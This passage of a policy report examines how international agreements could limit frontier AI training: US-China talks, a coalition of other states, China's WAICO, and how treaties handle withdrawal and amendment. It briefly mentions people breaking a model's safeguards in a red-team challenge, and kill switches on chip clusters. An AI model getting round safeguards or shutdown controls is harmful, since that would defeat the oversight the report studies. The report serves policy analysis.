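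Combining AI with trade helped to start the AI talks. The presidents were already meeting about trade, which gave officials deadlines and direct access to both leaders. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September, but analysts in the article valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. The talks also survived the November chip controls, a serious provocation that restricted the computing power Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump that week.

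There is much less evidence that trade concessions have led to any restraint. Neither government has announced a tariff cut or a chip licence in return for a commitment on AI. The Board of Trade covers about $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, which plainly excludes advanced chips. Chips would be the obvious thing to offer, but Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200s it could already buy because it was trying to build up its own suppliers. That makes older chips, at least, a weaker offer.

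The arrangement is also fragile because the AI talks might stop if the tariff truce collapsed, just when an incident would be most dangerous. Dedicating technical staff to the incident channel, as Triolo suggests, would give it some protection, since they could keep answering calls during a trade dispute.

The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The wider G20 is unlikely to produce an AI agreement this year. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had hollowed out the agenda. Washington has also not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ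 και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*. Britain, which chairs the group in 2027, intends to invite them again, but the possible priorities an official described concern debt and development finance.

### A coalition without either power

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is the nearest thing to a coalition of other states. The list published by Finland's president has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, but her signature does not commit EU members that did not sign, such as France. Other countries' leaders can still endorse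 the call.

Besides mandatory tests, the signatories want companies to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want members to explore a UN institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross "capability thresholds". These thresholds would be based on what a model can do, so they would not go out of date as quickly as a limit in FLOP, but somebody would have to test each model to know whether it had crossed one.

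The United States and China did not sign, and neither did India, Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom and Japan have two of the best-known government institutes for testing advanced models. Taiwan is also missing, and it is essential to the chip supply chain, as are Japan and South Korea. The coalition does include the Netherlands and Germany, which could in theory hold up chip production everywhere. A threat to do so is hard to believe, because they would be taking on the United States and damaging their own best companies.

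These countries could still agree on one set of tests, pool their evaluators and exchange incident reports without permission from Washington or Beijing. Smaller members such as Moldova or Kenya could then rely on the results. The group could also draft treaty text that larger powers might later adopt. But it could not restrain most frontier training, because that takes place in other countries.

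### Could the coalition use its market?

Such a group can influence companies it does not govern mainly through market pressure. Jurisdictional certification and Macron's plan for the Paris Call both rely on this. The Call for Control sets no condition for market access, but its signatories could add one.

The countries that join might refuse to let anyone sell access to a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until one of their institutes had tested it. A developer would compare the cost of the test with its income from those countries. If the whole EU took part, the market would include about 450 million people and many large businesses, so most developers would probably accept the test. Companies tend to sell the same model everywhere, so Americans and Indians would benefit from the test even if their countries hadn't joined.

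The pressure would stop working when compliance became more burdensome. A company might spend a few weeks on tests to keep its European customers, but it would be much less likely to abandon its next training run for them. It could also release new models months later in coalition countries than elsewhere, and voters in those countries might blame their own governments for the delay. The pressure would not apply at all to models that a developer uses only for its own research.

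Europe's experience so far gives the idea mixed support. Companies and governments outside the EU adapted to its data protection law, the GDPR, because they wanted access to its market. In Völkerrechtsblog, Huang observes that the AI Act's hoped-for influence abroad has yet to appear. This judgement is early, since the Act's duties are still coming into effect, but it is a reason not to assume that the Act will repeat the GDPR's success.

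Retaliation is a further risk, as Canada found with its digital tax. Twenty countries acting together would be harder to intimidate than one, as long as they did not make separate deals. Applying the same test to their own developers and publishing the results would make the rule difficult to portray as protectionism.

With 1.4 billion people, India is probably the most valuable absent country for this strategy. The Tribune argues that competition between American and Chinese companies for markets gives countries like India leverage. It urges India to use it to shape the definitions of "incident" and "capability threshold" before the United States and China settle them between themselves. India has kept its options open so far. It belongs to Pax Silica but has stayed out of China's AI organisation, and it hosted a global AI summit in February.

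A coalition that grew to include India, Japan, South Korea and Britain would have a much larger market and a far stronger position in the chip supply chain. It would still need a plan for the United States and China. A more detailed text might make it harder for them to join, because great powers rarely accept rules that others wrote. Hoxtell makes the related point that the future value of the Council of Europe's convention depends partly on ratifications beyond Europe.

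### China's organisation for everyone

China already has a treaty that other countries can join, which establishes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is not part of the UN, but *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body whose members include several former Soviet states. None of these functions would limit training, and support for open-source models could make it harder to stop dangerous ones from spreading.

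The first 29 signatories of the Waico agreement included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). None were G7 or EU countries, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the agreement had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). Kazakhstan signed both this agreement and the Call for Control, so a country can join both.

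WAICO's agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November. The Russian site Klerk.ru says the agreement itself took effect that day, but it may have confused the agreement with the decree. Members' representatives have already held a first meeting in Beijing.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees a potential problem in such an early start. WAICO's Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and decides by consensus, but if every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With three members, two could outvote the third and set rules that would already be in place when the other 35 founders ratified. If all 38 took part, 26 would make a quorum and as few as 18 votes could decide. These voting rules could let the organisation act much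 faster than the WTO, but they would also give a country that feared being in the minority a reason to stay away.

The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. It could plausibly do so through standards. If governments in dozens of developing countries buy only AI systems that meet WAICO's standards, companies elsewhere will have to meet them to sell there. That would give China influence over the use of AI in hospitals and schools, but it would not reveal what is happening in a data centre in Texas or Shanghai.

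Huang's proposal for the organisation was much more ambitious. The organisation would set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. Richer members would pay into a technology transfer fund, and members would share a pool of computing power. Each state would have an equal voice in the plenary bodies, which Huang thinks would give poorer countries real influence. The states with the most compute would probably see that as a reason not to join.

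### What developing countries want

Access is the most frequent demand. At WAICO's meeting in Beijing, the Iranian diplomat Mohammad Reza Ghaebi called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, and warned that technological restrictions widen the gap between countries (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Iran is under heavy sanctions, so it has an unusually direct interest in access. But the signatories of the Call for Control, including Kenya and South Africa, also say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

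Countries without leading AI companies also want a say in the rules. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said in Shanghai the day after the WAICO signing (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). This is difficult to grant in a treaty on frontier training, because two governments could settle the main questions faster alone. But those two would still need other countries to report smuggled chips and hidden data centres, and governments may cooperate more willingly with rules they helped to write.

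The third concern is policy space. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in October that every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently and to follow a path that suits its conditions, according to Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak* (2026). China gains from this argument because it wants those countries as customers and allies, but Mottley said much the same in Barbados. India has also consistently argued that AI governance must not make the gap in capabilities permanent.

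A training limit without compensation would do that. A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP formally treats all countries alike, but countries that have already trained larger models would keep using them. Most developing countries would lose nothing in the short run, since none of their companies are close to the limit. They object to how it would affect them later, and a treaty could partly address this with guaranteed access to existing models, help with running them, and a seat on the body that reviews the limit.

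### What the United Nations can add

The UN General Assembly created two AI processes in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members and assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments discuss it. Neither can impose a duty on a state or a company.

The panel could still help with the disagreement over how dangerous AI is. According to The Tribune, it said that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. If the panel also proposed a definition of a serious incident, Washington and Beijing could use that definition in their channel, and the signatories of the Call could use it in their reports. China would find a definition from the panel easier to accept than one from Washington, and Washington would find it easier to accept than one from WAICO.

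A binding UN treaty is a harder prospect. The General Assembly can adopt a text by majority vote, so no single country could block it, but states that voted against it would not have to join. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. An AI treaty with 150 members that lacked both leading powers, the United States and China, could share out benefits and set common standards, but it could not stop a dangerous training run in either country.

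The older Non-Proliferation Treaty grew more successfully. It took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states had ratified it. China and France, the other two nuclear powers it recognises, stayed out until 1992, and almost every country is now a party. Drafters of an AI treaty could include a similar minimum participation clause that names the United States and China, but either country could then delay the treaty indefinitely by not ratifying it.

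Drafters could reduce that drawback by bringing different duties into force at different times. Incident reports, common tests and help for countries without their own evaluators could begin once 20 states had ratified, a number the signatories of the Call could reach by themselves. The limit on training would take effect only after the United States and China had joined. By then the members would have trained inspectors and tried out the tests, so the two countries could see how the system worked in practice before deciding whether to join.

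## How can a treaty let states leave or adapt without falling apart?

A government that ratifies a training limit in 2027 cannot know what AI will be able to do in 2032, or whether its rivals will keep their word. A right to leave makes that risk easier to accept. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* compares exit clauses to an insurance policy. More states will ratify a treaty they can leave if it turns out badly, and they may also accept stricter duties. But if the United States and China can each leave easily, each has less reason to open its data centres to inspectors, because the other may soon be free of the limit.

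Negotiators have to decide how hard to make leaving the treaty. If leaving is too easy, states do it whenever compliance becomes burdensome, but making it too hard keeps some states from joining and leads others to stay in and cheat.

States seldom leave treaties. Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, all from 191 agreements. Leaving damages relations with the remaining members, which Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* found ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years. Countries outside the treaty did not react this way. After exits from security and economic treaties, the damage spread to other subjects. Even so, an effect of this size would do little to deter a government that thought superintelligence was within reach.

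### The ways out of a treaty

A state that withdraws from a treaty, which lawyers also call denunciation, ends its own membership. It must obey the treaty during the notice period, which is the time between announcing its withdrawal and leaving. A state can make a reservation when it joins, which excludes or changes a duty for that state alone. Expiry ends the treaty for everyone on a set date, while an amendment changes its terms and keeps it in force.

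Reservations would work badly for a training limit, because China would not accept inspections that the United States had opted out of. The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement allow no reservations.

If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules. The parties can release a member at any time if they all agree. Otherwise, under Article 56, a state can leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave a UN human rights covenant that had no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that the country needed the consent of every other party, and three years later North Korea submitted an overdue report as a member.

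Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties was a compromise. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the convention, had wanted to let states leave commercial treaties but to keep disarmament treaties in force indefinitely. A frontier AI treaty has features of both, so its drafters would be wise to state whether members can leave.

A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, although *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that legal scholars disagree about whether this works in practice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the article covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone drafting an AI treaty today would foresee this one.

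### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. No one else has to accept its reasons, but the party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of the events.

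*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of nuclear assistance. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections of two storage sites, and the following month North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, after opening direct talks with the United States. Those talks led to a 1994 agreement to halt North Korea's production of weapons-grade material.

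That agreement broke down in 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day. It argued that it had already given notice in 1993, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* explains. The general view was that a new three-month notice period had to run, until 10 April. The Security Council met on 9 April but only expressed concern, after China had stalled a critical statement. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Council then imposed sanctions.

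Du Preez and Potter warned in 2003 that other states might follow. Finke reports that none had by July 2026, and that the United States and some other governments still do not recognise the exit. The treaty therefore survived, but it did not stop the one state that left from building weapons. The notice period helped in 1993, when both sides wanted to bargain, but achieved nothing in 2003.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

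The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against long-range missiles. Their treaty had no end date. Its exit clause was much like the NPT's but required six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The United States left in June 2002.

Because the treaty had only two sides, this ended it. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force. The two countries still pursued some arms control, having signed a new treaty on nuclear weapons in May. But a training limit between only the United States and China would be just as easy for either country to end.

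### Leaving the Paris Agreement twice

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal until the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and it must then wait another year to leave. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017 but could not give notice until November 2019. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election, and the United States rejoined 107 days later. By January 2025 the three years had passed again, so Trump's second withdrawal took only the one-year notice period, ending in January 2026.

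No party other than the United States had left the Paris Agreement by July 2026, according to Finke, and Schmidt notes that other members responded to the first US exit by reaffirming their commitment. The agreement could continue because each country sets its own target, and Germany's emissions cuts still help even if the United States makes none. But restraint on superintelligence may be worth nothing once a state capable of building it has left the treaty.

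The waiting period delayed the first exit long enough that, by the time it ended, voters had just elected a president who had promised to rejoin. An AI treaty could include a similar waiting period, but being unable to leave for several years might deter states that expect the technology to change much sooner.

### When should a training limit be relaxed?

States might also want to end a treaty because it has succeeded. MIRI's draft would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but it leaves the details open. Finke looked for a clearer end condition in nuclear treaties (START and its successor New START, the NPT, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons), the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Paris and ozone agreements. None specifies what must be achieved before the whole treaty can end. Their exit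 terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

Finke therefore considers which conditions might trigger an increase in a compute limit agreed by China and the NATO countries, and judges each by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it captures whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to meet it only on paper. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out. It has precedent if similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

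| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
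| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Some of these grades are debatable. The high grade for verifying an absence of incidents is hard to reconcile with Finke's point that it can be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. A state that wanted to keep the limit could also stage an incident. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, so the treaty would have to define which incidents count.

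A limit that expires on a fixed date is simple, but developers who expect it to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race. A joint worldwide project would let its members balance progress against safety, but if the limit ends only once certain states join, any one of them could keep it in force by staying out.

Only progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, gets a high grade for accuracy. A council of experts could judge whether the overall risk had fallen, though governments might reject its view. The treaty could instead name specific achievements, such as a mathematical proof that a system cannot cause certain harms, or a capable model that resists every attempt to misuse it. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test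 questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limit after the first result would have been too early.

### Five years, then a vote

Finke recommends a treaty that combines several of these conditions. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

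The plan follows the ozone convention in leaving the hard decisions until later, but its restrictions would apply from the first day. This is sensible given how little anyone knows about what would make AI safe.

A treaty with a five-year term is most vulnerable when it comes up for extension. If every party must agree, a single government that wants to race can end the treaty by refusing. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could decide instead. Letting a majority decide is a tested alternative. The NPT provided for this after 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. New START shows the risk of allowing only one short extension. Its parties could extend it once, by up to five years, and did so in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

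A fixed compute limit also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. At the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, so after five years a developer could achieve with a legal training run what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. Unless the treaty also restricted research, as MIRI proposes, its members would need a way to tighten the limit well before they discussed relaxing it.

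### Where the four months come from

Finke bases the notice period on the danger that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but one company has completed a frontier facility in about four months. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free of the treaty when the outsider's data centre was ready.

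This works only if the member notices immediately. If it needs two months to discover the site and decide, the outsider can train for two months before the member is free, and a large cluster can pass 10^26 FLOP in about one month. The outsider might also avoid construction by renting existing data centres or finding a better algorithm. Four months is the record construction time, though, and most projects take longer.

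AI is advancing so fast in 2026 that any fixed notice period looks long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of software task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. If an unrestricted outsider kept up that rate, its models could handle tasks about twice as long after four months' notice, and about ten times as long after the twelve months in MIRI's draft. Four months is therefore defensible for this scenario, though it may still be too long.

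The remaining members, by contrast, need time to change the departing state's mind or prepare for its exit, and four months is barely more than North Korea's three. A longer notice period may also attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. Pollution changes slowly, so the finding may not apply to AI. If members tracked chip sales well, they would learn of an outsider's plans before construction started and could accept longer notice periods.

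Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty could build frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That precedent is doubtful because, by Finke's account, several parties broke the naval limits or their spirit, and after Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, the treaty ended for every party two years later.

### Making a departing state give up its chips

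A state that leaves an AI treaty keeps whatever it acquired as a member. MIRI would prevent this by requiring the state to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during the notice period. After leaving, the state could still face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. MIRI found no withdrawal clause in earlier treaties that goes this far.

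Such a rule would strongly deter a small member from leaving. But it is hard to imagine the United States surrendering most of the world's AI compute on leaving, and no other party could force it to. MIRI also mentions devices that do not rely on a departing state's cooperation. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side shut them down permanently, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These devices would give a state far more to lose by leaving, but a government might refuse to join a treaty that let its main rival shut down its data centres.

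### Changing the limits without a new treaty

States have less reason to leave a treaty that keeps up with the technology. Ordinary amendments are too slow to keep a treaty current. The parties to the NPT have never adopted one. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board, and then binds only the states that ratify it.

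Other treaties separate technical details from the main text. If the Chemical Weapons Convention's executive council recommends a technical change, the change takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on an already covered chemical without new ratifications. An AI treaty could similarly put its FLOP thresholds, definition of a chip cluster and list of tests in an annex.

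MIRI's draft has the fastest procedure. Suppose the agency tests a model trained legally with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and finds that it can do much of the work of AI research. The director-general could lower the training limit that day, and the change could last up to thirty days without American and Chinese approval. Without this power, a company with 10,000 H100s could complete a similar run in about a day, while diplomats were still arranging a meeting. The thirty-day limit protects the two governments from an official who overreacts, but the draft leaves unclear whether the director-general could reissue a change that had lapsed. A clearer rule would forbid reissuing a change without new evidence and would allow emergency changes only to tighten limits.

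Fast amendment also makes the right to leave more valuable. Parties outside MIRI's two-member council could be bound by stricter rules they never approved, and withdrawal would be their only real protection.

### Leaving a trade agreement

Leaving a trade agreement is formally easy. The USMCA and the WTO both require only six months' notice, and a state doesn't have to cite extraordinary events. But a state that leaves gives up its better access to the other members' markets. Under the Vienna Convention, it also has to leave the whole agreement unless the text or the other parties allow it to drop one part. A government that disliked an AI chapter would therefore have to risk its car or beef exports to escape it, and the exporters would probably object. A standalone AI treaty has no exporters to defend it unless it contains trade measures.

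The penalty for leaving varies. A country that leaves a bilateral trade agreement but stays in the WTO can usually fall back on ordinary WTO tariffs, which are low for many goods. Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that states set exit costs through provisions such as withdrawal and expiry clauses, and that multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to have low exit costs.

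States with large markets can also use exit to rewrite the rules. After negotiating the WTO agreements in the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old GATT, which gave developing countries special benefits. The developing countries then had to accept the whole new package, as Helfer describes. A state with a large market could similarly threaten to leave a trade agreement unless its partners weakened the AI chapter.

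An unrelated dispute could have the same effect. If the USMCA had contained a frontier safety test, the American refusal in July 2026 to extend the agreement would have put the test in doubt too, even though AI safety was hardly part of the dispute. Negotiators could reduce this risk with a survival clause like those in many investment treaties, which protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. In an AI chapter, such a clause could keep inspectors at declared data centres for several years after the tariff concessions end.
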